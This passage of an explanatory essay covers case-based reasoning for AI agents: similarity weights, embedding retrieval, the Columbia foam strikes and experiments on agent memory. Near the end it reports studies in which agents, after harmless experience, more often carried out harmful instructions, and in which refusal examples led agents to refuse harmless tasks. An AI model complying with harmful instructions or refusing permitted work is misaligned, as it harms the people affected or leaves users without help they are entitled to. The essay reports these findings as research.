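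If the agent puts a very large weight on one of these features, it predicts every omitted case perfectly. Adding another perfect feature would increase the penalty without reducing the error, so about four fits tie for best, each using a single meaningless feature. These fits agree on all eight past incidents but probably not on a ninth, because four random features would all make the same prediction about it only one time in eight.

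Adding cases quickly reduces the number of features that fit every incident by chance. With 16 incidents, eight of which lost data, the expected number falls to 0.015. But the agent can also combine features, and a few of the 124,750 pairs among 500 features would still fit all 16 incidents by chance.

Similarity weights are at least less prone to overfitting than linear regression, which can fit any results exactly if it has enough features. The agent predicts each case's result only from the results of other cases. If its memory holds just two cases, with results of 0 and 1, it will predict both wrongly however many features it uses.

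A new case can also change how much every old case counts. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) argue in *Learning What is Similar* that this is one reason a single precedent can have so much influence. In the example, a ninth incident would have a one-half chance of refuting each meaningless feature, and the agent would then reweight all its earlier cases. Learned weights are therefore unstable when the agent has few cases in memory.

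### Similar problems must have similar results

Even if the agent has identified the right features, an average over similar cases is useful only if similar problems have similar results under the same act. Let *f*(*x*) be the act's expected utility in problem *x*, and *d*(*x*, *x*′) the distance between two problems. The smoothness condition is that, for some number *L*,

|*f*(*x*) - *f*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′)

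A small *L* means that utility changes slowly as problems become less alike. Each past result is then at most *L* times its distance away from the right answer, apart from luck. The error of the weighted average therefore satisfies

error ≤ *L* × Σ *s*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ and *d*ᵢ are the similarity and distance of case *i*. If luck also affects the results, with a standard deviation of σ and independently in each case, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of σ / √*n*, where *n* = (Σ *s*ᵢ)² / Σ *s*ᵢ² is the effective number of cases.

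If the database agent's weights came from the exponential formula, a similarity of *s* corresponds to a distance of √(-ln *s*). The failover that lost data is then at a distance of 0.47, and the two successful ones are each at 1.10. Their weighted average distance is 0.74, and the effective number of cases is only 2.4.

The data loss and the successes differ by 110 in utility and are at most 0.47 + 1.10 = 1.57 apart, so *L* must be at least 110 / 1.57 ≈ 70 unless luck explains the difference in utility. With *L* = 70, the average of -52.9 for failing over could be off by as much as 70 × 0.74 = 52. Under this bound, the true expected utility could be anywhere between -105 and -1.

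For this choice, the closest case is more informative than the average. Under the smoothness condition, the utility of failing over is at most -100 + 0.47 × *L*. Failing over can match the -2 for freezing writes only if *L* is above about 207, three times the minimum. So the agent can have fairly good reason to avoid failing over even though it can't predict how bad the result would be.

But software often violates the smoothness condition. A database may run normally when its disk is 99% full and stop when the disk fills completely. One missing line in a configuration file can make an otherwise harmless restart fail. Around such thresholds, *L* is so large that the bound is useless. The proof that learned weights converge also requires a continuous relationship between features and results.

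Adding features makes these problems worse because cases become sparse. In their proof, Argenziano and Gilboa divide the space of possible problems into small cubes and wait until each contains at least two cases. If every feature ranges from -1 to 1, and problems less than 0.5 apart have similar enough results, the proof uses 128 cubes for two features, about 1.8 million for five and 107 trillion for ten. An agent may need far fewer cases than the proof requires, but if the number needed grows this quickly with each added feature, no incident log could supply enough.

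If the agent weights all features equally, irrelevant features also make a related incident hard to find. Suppose each incident is recorded as 500 yes-or-no features, of which ten matter and the rest are random. An old incident with the same cause as the present failure matches it on all ten but will differ from it on about 245 of the others. An unrelated incident will differ from it on about 250 of the 500. Both counts have a standard deviation of about 11, so the unrelated incident will look closer more than a third of the time. In a log with one related incident and 100 unrelated ones, the closest match will almost always be unrelated.

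A change in the system adds an error that more old cases can't reduce. Suppose the company used to make the primary wait until every replica had confirmed each change, then turned this off to speed up the database. Past failovers were safe because every replica was up to date. They are now poor evidence that a new failover would be safe, but the old records may not mention the setting, because it never varied. Contiggiani and colleagues let an agent revise the space in which it measures distance when a new feature appears. To do this properly, the database agent has to fill in the old setting for every past case. If it ignores the missing entries, the old successes will look as similar to a new failure as they did before the change.

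### Shared features must be causally relevant

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little until someone specifies in what respects. Any two things share countless properties, so just counting them would make everything equally similar to everything else.

People's judgments of similarity shift with the question. Giallanza, Rogers and Cohen, in *An Integrated Model of Semantics and Control, Part 2*, recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati. When asked whether Paris, Berlin or York is most similar to London, most people choose York, but when Liverpool replaces Berlin, most choose Paris. Presumably the first list makes people think of countries and the second of capitals. Giallanza and colleagues argue that people adjust which features count to suit the context. For example, a raven resembles a robin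 in what it eats, but it resembles a skunk to a painter choosing colors.

An agent needs the same flexibility. To predict whether failing over will lose data, the database agent should compare how far behind the replicas were. For predicting how long a restart will take, the size of the database may matter more. A single similarity weight for each pair of incidents can't serve both purposes.

Mary Hesse proposed a stricter condition in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). An analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features are causally connected to the result in the known case, and the two situations don't differ in a way that would break this connection. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha similarly requires the person making the analogy to state the connection and have some reason to think it could hold in the new situation.

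By these standards, the past data loss deserves a high weight if the other replicas are behind again, even if the two reports have little else in common. It doesn't matter whether both incidents triggered the same alarm or happened at the same hour.

The philosopher of science John Norton argues that facts about the particular subject, rather than a general formula, justify an analogy. If he is right, agents have no universal similarity function to discover, and an engineer would have to justify the weights separately for databases, reactors and financial markets.

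An agent can know enough about causes to judge which cases are similar and still need those cases, because it may understand only part of the causal chain. For example, it can know that promoting an outdated replica loses data without knowing why the replicas disagree. After a surprise, an agent will often have this kind of partial knowledge, even if none of its models explains the whole failure. Trustworthy similarity weights therefore depend partly on models, which makes a case-based rule less independent of them than it appears from its formula.

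*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents (2026)*, a survey, suggests storing causal information in the records themselves by having the agent label each record with the earlier event that probably caused it. A search could then follow these links to an event that looks nothing like the current error message. The survey describes such methods as largely unexplored. A language model could also guess the wrong cause and mislabel the record.

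### Columbia and selective memory

An agent can weight every case in its memory correctly and still be misled if the memory omits the cases that matter most. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows several ways this can happen.

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

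The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) examined why NASA kept flying the shuttle when it knew that foam was breaking off the external tank. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA replaced more than 300 heat-protection tiles. Debris caused some damage on every later flight, but the shuttles kept landing safely. Engineers and managers gradually began treating foam strikes as a maintenance issue. They called some strikes "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had seen before and believed it understood.

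In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the bipod ramp, a foam-covered area where the shuttle was attached to the tank. At the review before the next launch, presenters argued that it was safe to fly because lost foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which the ramp was known to have lost foam. The second launch after the October flight was Columbia's. The board criticized managers for using past success to justify future flights without an engineering analysis.

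Counting all 112 flights makes the evidence look much stronger than it was. If 112 comparable flights all end safely, one can be 95% confident that the risk per flight is below 2.6%. But most of these flights were not known to have lost foam from the ramp. Three safe flights after such a loss rule out only risks above 63%, at the same level of confidence. Anyone at the review could have done this calculation.

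The records were also incomplete. Of 113 missions, only 72 had pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp had lost foam. The board counted seven losses, or about 10% of the flights with usable pictures, two of which nobody noticed until after the accident. Before the launch that followed the October loss, NASA's safety office had estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off the same area. Its calculation covered only 61 flights and in effect treated flights without pictures as flights without losses. It also included the right ramp, where nobody had ever seen foam come off.

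Missing pictures can also create a false pattern. Five of the seven known losses happened on Columbia, but the board concluded that this was probably because more of Columbia's missions had pictures of the ramp. There were pictures for 26 of its 28 missions, compared with only 14 of Discovery's 30. An agent that learned its similarity weights from these records could have treated the identity of the shuttle as an important feature.

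The most relevant warning was a near miss in 1988, when debris from a booster rocket hit the shuttle Atlantis, left 707 marks and knocked off a tile. The tile happened to be over a thick aluminum plate, and the mission's commander, Robert "Hoot" Gibson, told the board that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. If an agent stored this case with "landed safely" as the result, the case would count in favor of flying. The agent needs to record how close the mission came to disaster, for example by adding the kind of hypothetical case that Gilboa and Schmeidler recommend.

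The ramp's design had also changed several times since the earlier flights, although the presentation claimed it was the same. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the same report, uses the phrase "normalization of deviance" for how a violation of the design requirements became normal.

### Memories that an agent never retrieves

AI agents add another filter, because they usually retrieve only a few records at a time. Some also delete records that don't seem to help. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, show why this is risky. For a given question, they write the value of a stored memory as

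value = probability of retrieval × value if retrieved

If the search never retrieves a record, deleting the record changes nothing, so its measured value is zero whether it contains nonsense or a warning that could prevent a disaster. On two benchmarks that test memory of long conversations, this problem affected 54% and 67% of the memories that the questions required.

One remedy is to reserve a few places in each task for records chosen at random. With two such places, an agent can try each of 32 records five or six times over 90 tasks. This raised the chance that a required record scored higher than an unnecessary one from 54% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent could run such trials on replayed incidents, where a bad suggestion does no damage.

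However, Behnam and Wang also found that a memory's value on past questions didn't predict its value on new ones. A record of a rare disaster, such as permanent data loss, might be no help in a thousand routine tasks and then be what the agent needs to choose correctly in the next one. The agent shouldn't delete it just because it hasn't been useful so far, especially since the deletion can't be undone.

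### Closeness between text embeddings

Most AI agents don't learn a weight for each feature. They convert each incident report into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train embedding models to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The agent then compares two embeddings **a** and **b** by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

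This is fast, because the agent has to process each report only once. *Jetriever (2026)* notes that searching by textual similarity is very effective when a question names the people, objects or events that matter. But a novel failure may share its cause with an old incident that people described in completely different words.

Cosine similarities also need adjusting before they can serve as similarity weights. A case-based rule depends on the ratios between weights, and texts about the same subject can have fairly high cosines even when they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose one relevant incident has a cosine of 0.7 and ten irrelevant ones each have 0.5. If the agent uses these numbers directly as weights, the relevant incident gets only 12% of the total.

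*ARGUS (2026)* is a system that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. Kubernetes alerts share much of their vocabulary even when the incidents are unrelated, which inflates the cosine similarity between them. The system therefore retrieves at most three past incidents and ignores any with a cosine of 0.55 or less. It also includes the root cause in the text of each stored incident, so that two incidents with the same alert but different faults have different embeddings. This is sensible, but the agent can't include the root cause of a new failure in its query because it doesn't know it yet.

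Embedding models also compare quantities poorly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. The two models they examined most closely both placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look more alike as text. On average, the models placed the nearer of two quantities closer 68% of the time, and the best model did so 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer and larger models were not clearly better. An agent that compares log entries this way could treat a replica 2.5 seconds behind as more like one 7.5 seconds behind than one 3 seconds behind.

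Similar wording can also hide an important error. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) compared 992 exam solutions using nine embedding methods. Solutions with close embeddings tended to have similar scores, but the relationship was modest. Two solutions can differ only by a crucial sign, and two correct solutions can look very different. Further tests suggested that the embeddings grouped solutions by surface features, as novices do. *StructSim* (2026) likewise concludes that existing methods for comparing ideas are of limited help in recognizing shared structure.

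People have a milder form of this problem. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning (2025)* summarizes studies in which people preferred analogies based on shared relationships, but surface similarity still affected which ones they could recall.

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test on system failures. After its agent resolves an incident, it writes a playbook, which is a set of repair instructions. The study compared three ways of finding relevant playbooks for 30 new incidents with familiar causes and 30 with unfamiliar causes. The first used embeddings, the second had a language model inspect the system and choose, and the third used detectors, short programs the agent had written earlier to check for a specific condition, such as a missing configuration file.

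| | Share of retrieved playbooks that were relevant | Share of relevant playbooks retrieved | Unfamiliar incidents with a false match | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 8% | 40% | 100% | 64 s |
| Language model | 53% | 77% | 17% | 483 s |
| Detectors | 48% | 73% | 30% | 11 s |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to embeddings. The method always returned the five closest playbooks, so it returned something even for unfamiliar incidents and couldn't be precise when only one or two playbooks were relevant. The playbooks also described faults in general terms, while the incidents consisted of concrete symptoms. But these are realistic conditions for an agent, and embeddings still missed most of the relevant playbooks. Li and colleagues point out that different causes often produce the same symptoms, so no method can find the right playbook from symptoms alone.

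Embeddings also have a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a search that must be able to return any set of *k* records out of *n*. If each embedding contains *d* numbers and every relevant record must outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ, then

*d* ≥ ln(number of possible sets) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

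For 1,000 records, sets of ten and γ = 0.1, an embedding needs at least 23 numbers. Real embeddings have many more, so this limit is unlikely to restrict an agent with an ordinary incident log. But real embedding models do much worse than the limit implies. In one test with 46 short texts about what people like, each question had two correct texts, and the best embedding model retrieved fewer than 60% of the correct texts in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 texts together, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

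This suggests that an agent should use embeddings only to make a long list of candidates, then have a language model read them. But the language model can't recover a record that the embeddings missed. *Jetriever* gives the example of a memory whose relevance is clear only to someone who knows that macarons contain almond flour. Rewriting the query doesn't solve this, because the agent would have to guess the connection before seeing what is in memory. *Jetriever* instead estimates the usefulness of every stored record, which is feasible if the memory is small enough. An agent that may be about to cause permanent damage could reasonably take the extra time.

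Some evidence suggests that language models represent deeper relationships. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure (2026)* compares distant subjects, such as descriptions of water and temperatures, and finds matching patterns in how models arrange them. For instance, the step from icy to boiling water corresponds to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. But the two subjects remain far apart, and the match is between patterns, not individual items, so an ordinary search for the closest embedding would not find it.

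### How much error the example can tolerate

An agent rarely knows its similarity weights precisely, but it can calculate how wrong they would have to be to change its choice. The case-based sum gave +2 for restarting the primary, -0.8 for freezing writes and -74 for failing over. The table shows how much one weight would have to change, with the others fixed, to alter the choice under both the sum and the similarity-weighted average.

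| Change | Limit under the sum | Limit under the average |
|---|---|---|
| Failing over beats restarting if the data-loss case (now 0.8) falls below | 0.04 | 0.042 |
| Freezing beats restarting if the successful restart (now 0.5) falls below | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Freezing beats restarting if the unsuccessful restart (now 0.2) rises above | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| Freezing beats restarting if memory lacks a restart disaster (-100) with a similarity above | 0.028 | 0.035 |

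Restarting remains the best choice even if the weights of the recorded cases contain large errors, but a single missing case could reverse this. If someone once restarted a primary and permanently lost data, and the agent has no record of it, that case would need a similarity of only 0.03 to the current one to make freezing the best act under the sum.

The agent could easily lack such a case. Its memory contains only two restarts, and two restarts without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above 78%, at 95% confidence. Even if the case is in memory, the agent might not retrieve it. A search that returns only the five closest incidents, or only those above a similarity cutoff, is likely to leave out a case with a similarity of 0.03. Leaving out an ordinary result hardly matters, since a result of +6 at that similarity adds only 0.18 to the score. But a result of -100 subtracts 3, which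 is more than the difference between restarting and freezing. The agent should therefore search separately for the worst recorded results of each act it is considering, including those from incidents that don't look very similar.

### Tests before relying on the weights

If the agent learned its weights from past results, it can check whether chance could produce the same fit by shuffling the results among the cases and repeating the whole fitting procedure. In the example with eight incidents and 500 features, about 98% of the shuffled data sets would also have a perfect fit, so a perfect fit on the real data is almost no evidence that the weights are right. The agent must select the features again after each shuffle, because keeping the feature it had already chosen would make the real fit look far more impressive than it is.

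An agent can also test its similarity weights by predicting each past incident using only earlier records. *Diviner (2026)*, a system that diagnoses failures in large-scale infrastructure, follows this rule when testing on old incidents, and excludes later revisions of the incident's own report. If those revisions were included, the agent might match two incidents because an engineer added the cause to both reports afterward. If errors increase after a particular date, the underlying system may have changed.

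The agent should repeat the choice with several sets of weights that fit past records about equally well. If restarting scores highest under one set and freezing under another, the records don't determine the answer, and the agent shouldn't rely on either score.

A simple test for embeddings is to edit the description of the current failure. Changing a replica's delay from 3 seconds to 300 should change which cases are closest, while renaming a server should not. The agent can also submit incidents that have no relevant precedent, as Li and colleagues did, and count how often the search returns a match anyway. A minimum similarity helps only if it separates these incidents from those with real precedents. *More Memory, Worse Agents (2026)* describes an agent that ignores the closest past tasks when their average similarity is below a minimum, and instead follows the policy that has worked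 best overall. This is a reasonable default for routine tasks, but in a novel failure, that policy may never have been tested under the current conditions.

The most valuable test is to check the live system for the cause that the two failures supposedly share. *Diviner* treats every retrieved precedent as a hypothesis until the agent has verified it with live tools. In the data-loss case, the agent would check whether the replicas are behind. If they are, the warning applies regardless of the cosine similarity between the two reports. Before restarting, the agent can look for unsaved changes that exist only in the primary's memory, since losing them is one way a restart could cause a disaster missing from the agent's records.

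## Experiments with AI agents that learn from past episodes

Many language-model agents keep records of what they have done and look them up before acting. This resembles the case-based rule, but the agents don't score each act, so experiments on them test a looser version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula. In other experiments, agents write a model of an unfamiliar environment and plan with it, which is closer to the model-based rule.

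### From a stored run to an action

A typical agent attempts a task in a run, a sequence of actions and their observed results. When the task ends, the agent stores the task description, the run and usually whether it succeeded. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the few stored runs whose task descriptions are most similar to the new one, often measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It adds those runs to the language model's prompt, and the model writes the next action.

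Many agents also use a language model to turn finished runs into short rules, such as "check that the new primary is up to date before failing over". A rule is quicker to read than a run, but the language model may have misjudged why the run succeeded or failed.

Under the formal rule, the similarity weights set how much each case counts. In a language-model agent, similarity usually determines only which records enter the prompt. No rule then sets how much each record counts, so the model may copy the fifth-closest run and ignore the closest. Most of these agents also store no utilities. If a record is labeled only "success" or "failure", the agent can't distinguish an interruption with a utility of -2 from a data loss with a utility of -100 unless the text describes the damage.

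The language model also has general knowledge of databases from its training, so its choice combines case-based and model-based reasoning in proportions that nobody set. This can help, because a language model that reads about the earlier data loss may suggest checking whether the replicas are behind, which the case-based sum could never do.

An agent's memory has to keep the relevant details of past episodes. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a memory system that shortens "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". They tested four systems for remembering conversations and found that retrieving more memories or using a stronger language model helped little and sometimes made the results worse. For an incident log, the equivalent mistake would be recording only that a failover "caused problems".

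### Episodic control

The idea of acting on stored episodes is older than language-model agents. In 2007, the neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan proposed "episodic control", in which an agent that recognizes a situation repeats the sequence of actions that worked best there before. They compared this with planning from a learned model in simple simulated environments. Episodic control was most useful when the agent had little experience and the environment was complex, because a model estimated from a few observations contains errors that add up over a long plan.

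Later researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. In 2016, Charles Blundell and colleagues built an agent that stored the highest total reward that had followed each act in each situation. In an unfamiliar situation, it averaged the stored values from the most similar situations. A 2017 successor by Alexander Pritzel and colleagues weighted the average by similarity and learned which situations to treat as similar, so it came close to the averaged case-based rule. Both agents learned Atari games from less experience than the standard methods of the time, although slower learners could eventually overtake them.

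Storing only the highest reward would be dangerous for the database agent. If failing over had led to a reward of -100 and later to +10 in the same situation, the agent would keep only the +10. Storing only the highest reward is reasonable in a game where the same act nearly always has the same result, but not where a good result may have been luck.

### Copying what worked before

Language-model agents tend to repeat the past outputs they retrieve from memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that answers questions about patient records by writing code, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored output was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may copy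 the mistake, store the copy and retrieve it again later.

They compared four policies for adding runs to memory. The table shows the success rate of each agent in percent.

| | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
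| Store runs that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The driving agent did worse with about 2,100 records, from storing every run, than with 180. The best policy for choosing which runs to store needs an answer key, which an agent facing a novel failure doesn't have. A language model is a more realistic judge. Storing only the runs it approved helped the patient-records agent a lot, but the driving agent still did worse than with its fixed starting set of records.

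The effect of deleting records depends just as much on the quality of the judge. Xiong and colleagues also let agents remove records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against the answer key, deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%, but when they used a language model as the judge, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model sometimes removed useful examples.

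### Raw runs, rules and temporary guidance

If agents copy their memories, it matters whether those memories record what happened or what someone concluded from it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (October 2026) compares four designs. One retrieves raw runs, another retrieves distilled rules, and a third retrieves both. The fourth, called "anti-persistence", stores only raw runs and their outcomes. For each task, it can have a language model write guidance from similar runs, and it discards that guidance when the task ends.

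The experiment used three text-based benchmarks: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, which added to its memory but did not change the language model. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on 134 household, 100 shopping or 60 science tasks that it had not trained on. They repeated this with three random seeds. The table gives average success rates in percent and includes, for comparison, a basic agent with no memory.

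| | No memory | Raw runs | Rules | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
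| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Memory usually helped, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. But adding rules to the raw runs made performance worse in seven of the nine settings, including all three benchmarks with Llama-4-Scout. On the science tasks, the Llama-4-Scout agent did worse with both rules and raw runs than with no memory. It made only about one call to its language model per science task when it had both, compared with five when it had raw runs alone, so it may have been giving up early, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

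With Gemma, having both was better than raw runs on the shopping and science tasks, and was the best of the four designs on science. So a larger memory is not always harmful. Temporary guidance beat raw runs in all nine settings, though by only one percentage point for Llama-4-Scout on the shopping tasks. It also needed slightly fewer calls to the language model, averaging 9.3 per task instead of 9.5.

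The study attributes the harm from stored rules to "error reproduction", in which a wrong rule influences a run, the agent stores the run, and a language model later derives the same wrong rule from it. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove the runs it influenced. For example, if the database agent wrongly concluded that restarting fixes every mismatch between replicas, it would respond to each mismatch with a restart, and its records would contain little evidence about other fixes.

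A direct test supports part of this explanation. The researchers had the agent write guidance for each task as before, but also store it for later use. Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household tasks fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models also did worse on the shopping tasks. This shows that storing the guidance did harm in these settings, but not that using faulty rules in a run led to more faulty rules. The evidence for that is only correlational. In most settings, rules derived from runs that had used a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves.

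### A selector that averages past rewards by similarity

The agent with temporary guidance also uses a formula very close to the averaged case-based rule to choose how to use its runs. It can read them directly, extract patterns of action from the successes, write a general strategy from the successes, or write warnings from the failures.

The selector keeps a log of which option the agent used for each task and how well it went. An attempt's reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra call to write guidance. For a new task, the selector finds up to ten of the most similar past tasks and gives each a weight:

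*w*ᵢ = similarity × γ^(age)

Negative similarities count as zero, and age is the number of log entries between that attempt and the newest one retrieved. With γ = 0.998, an attempt counts half as much once it is about 350 entries older. The score of each option is

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

The first part is the weighted average of the rewards *r*ᵢ from attempts that used this option. The second part is an exploration bonus, where *N* is the number of past tasks retrieved, *n* is the number that used the option, and *c* is 0.5. The bonus is larger for options the agent has rarely tried on similar tasks.

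In the paper's example, an agent must heat an egg and put it on the dining table. Among ten similar tasks, two used warnings based on failures and earned an average reward of 0.65. Adding the bonus of 0.5 × √(ln 10 / 2) = 0.54 gives a score of 1.19. The general strategy has an average reward of 0.30 and the same bonus, so it scores 0.84. The agent therefore writes warnings, including one against heating an object before picking it up.

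With Qwen3-Coder-Next, this selector beat a random choice and every option used on its own, on both the household and the shopping tasks. But the result was sensitive to γ. With no discount for age (γ = 1), success fell from 96.0% to 88.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 48.7% on shopping tasks. Retrieving raw runs achieved 50.7% on shopping tasks, which was also better than the selector with either of the two faster discounts tested. It is unclear why such a mild discount would matter so much, so the selector's advantage on shopping tasks may be fragile.

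The selector chooses how to use memory, so exploring carries little risk. Exploring among repairs would be much riskier. Suppose the database agent applied the formula to its six cases, with utilities divided by 100 to fit the scale and no discount for age. Restarting would score 0.03 + 0.47 = 0.50, and freezing writes would score -0.02 + 0.67 = 0.65. The agent would freeze writes, a cautious choice, but only because it had tried freezing least often. The selector also tries every option at least three times before relying on the scores, and later picks one at random 10% of the time. An agent that chose repairs this way would sometimes restore last night's backup, if that were an option, regardless of its score.

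### Failures on tasks the agent could already solve

If memory helps an agent solve ten more tasks but makes it fail three it could solve before, its average score rises and hides the new failures. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 355 such failures across five memory methods, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and classified the cause.

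| Cause of the failure | Number |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong memory item | 70 |
| It applied a valid item where it didn't hold | 41 |
| It misused a valid item | 45 |
| It followed one item although memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to any memory item | 171 |

In 184 cases, or 52%, the agent failed while following a memory item. One stored rule held that a household task was complete once an object lay next to a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent saw only the rule. The classification relies on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused its choice.

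Many of the other 171 failures may have been bad luck, because language-model agents behave differently from one run to the next. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task on each try will solve it three times in a row 73% of the time and can still fail on the fourth. Attributing every such failure to memory would overstate the harm memory does.

Lee and colleagues therefore measured how often the agent fails by chance. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least two of three runs without memory. They then ran the agent three more times, still without memory, and it failed in 9.7% of its attempts at the solved tasks. Memory methods should be compared with this rerun baseline. A method with a 9% failure rate on solved tasks would look harmful if compared with zero, but it is no worse than running the agent again without memory.

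Their own method stores each lesson with links to a short diagnosis of the run it came from and to the raw run. The agent reads all the lessons first. The instructions tell it to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and after any action that fails.

| | Average score | Failure rate on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (rerun) |
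| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their source runs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

These averages cover eight sets of tasks, including household chores, Minecraft crafting and customer service. Most of the gain over having no memory came from the lessons, and the links added 3.2 points. Three older memory methods averaged between 80.3 and 81.7. With another language model, tested on three of the eight sets, lessons raised the average from 71.2 to 90.9, and adding links raised it to 92.7.

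The links probably help for more than one reason. The agent opened a source in 22% of its runs on easy text-based tasks and 44% on hard ones. The advantage over lessons alone was largest, at 17.3 points, when an action had just failed and the agent looked for a specific fact. But the agent also did somewhat better in runs where it never opened a source, and it reported using fewer lessons in those runs. Being told to check lessons may have made it more selective about which ones to follow.

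In the crafting and science tasks, lessons from failed runs helped the agent more than lessons from successes. But when it had only lessons from failures and no links, it failed on more than 9% of the tasks it could already solve. With links, the rates were 7.1% for crafting and 8.9% for science. This risk matters for the database agent because its most important record is a failure. "Never fail over" would be a bad lesson to draw from that record, and the original incident report would show that the trouble was an outdated replica.

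*More Memory, Worse Agents* recommends discarding rules after use, while Lee and colleagues keep them. The two results are compatible because both methods keep the original runs, which a later reader can use to discover that a rule was wrong.

### Harmless experience can make agents less cautious

An agent can also learn a bad habit from runs that contain no mistakes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks. They then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured how often the agents carried them out.

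Experience from past runs increased the rate of unsafe behavior for all seven language models on all three safety benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On household tasks, it rose from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more past runs, even though each of those runs was harmless.

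A longer prompt can also make a language model behave worse, so the researchers tested for this by replacing the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. In a version where GPT-4o kept adding to its memory, experience raised its rate of unsafe behavior on the web tasks from 37% to 51%, while the extra instructions raised it only to 38%. The content of the memories was therefore responsible. When the researchers read the unsafe runs, they found that most of the agents had picked up routines for completing tasks, such as opening something and putting an object inside.

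This is only indirect evidence about the database agent, which faces a novel failure rather than a harmful instruction. But its log could have the same bias, because engineers write reports about the repairs they carried out and may rarely record a decision to stop and ask for help. The obvious remedy is to store those decisions too, though Zhao and colleagues found that examples of refusing made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless tasks.

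### Success rates hide rare disasters

Almost all of these tasks are low-stakes and repeatable. If an agent breaks a simulated microwave or buys the wrong shirt in a simulated shop, researchers reset the environment and continue. Agents can fail hundreds of times during training, which would be unacceptable if a failure could permanently destroy a company's data.

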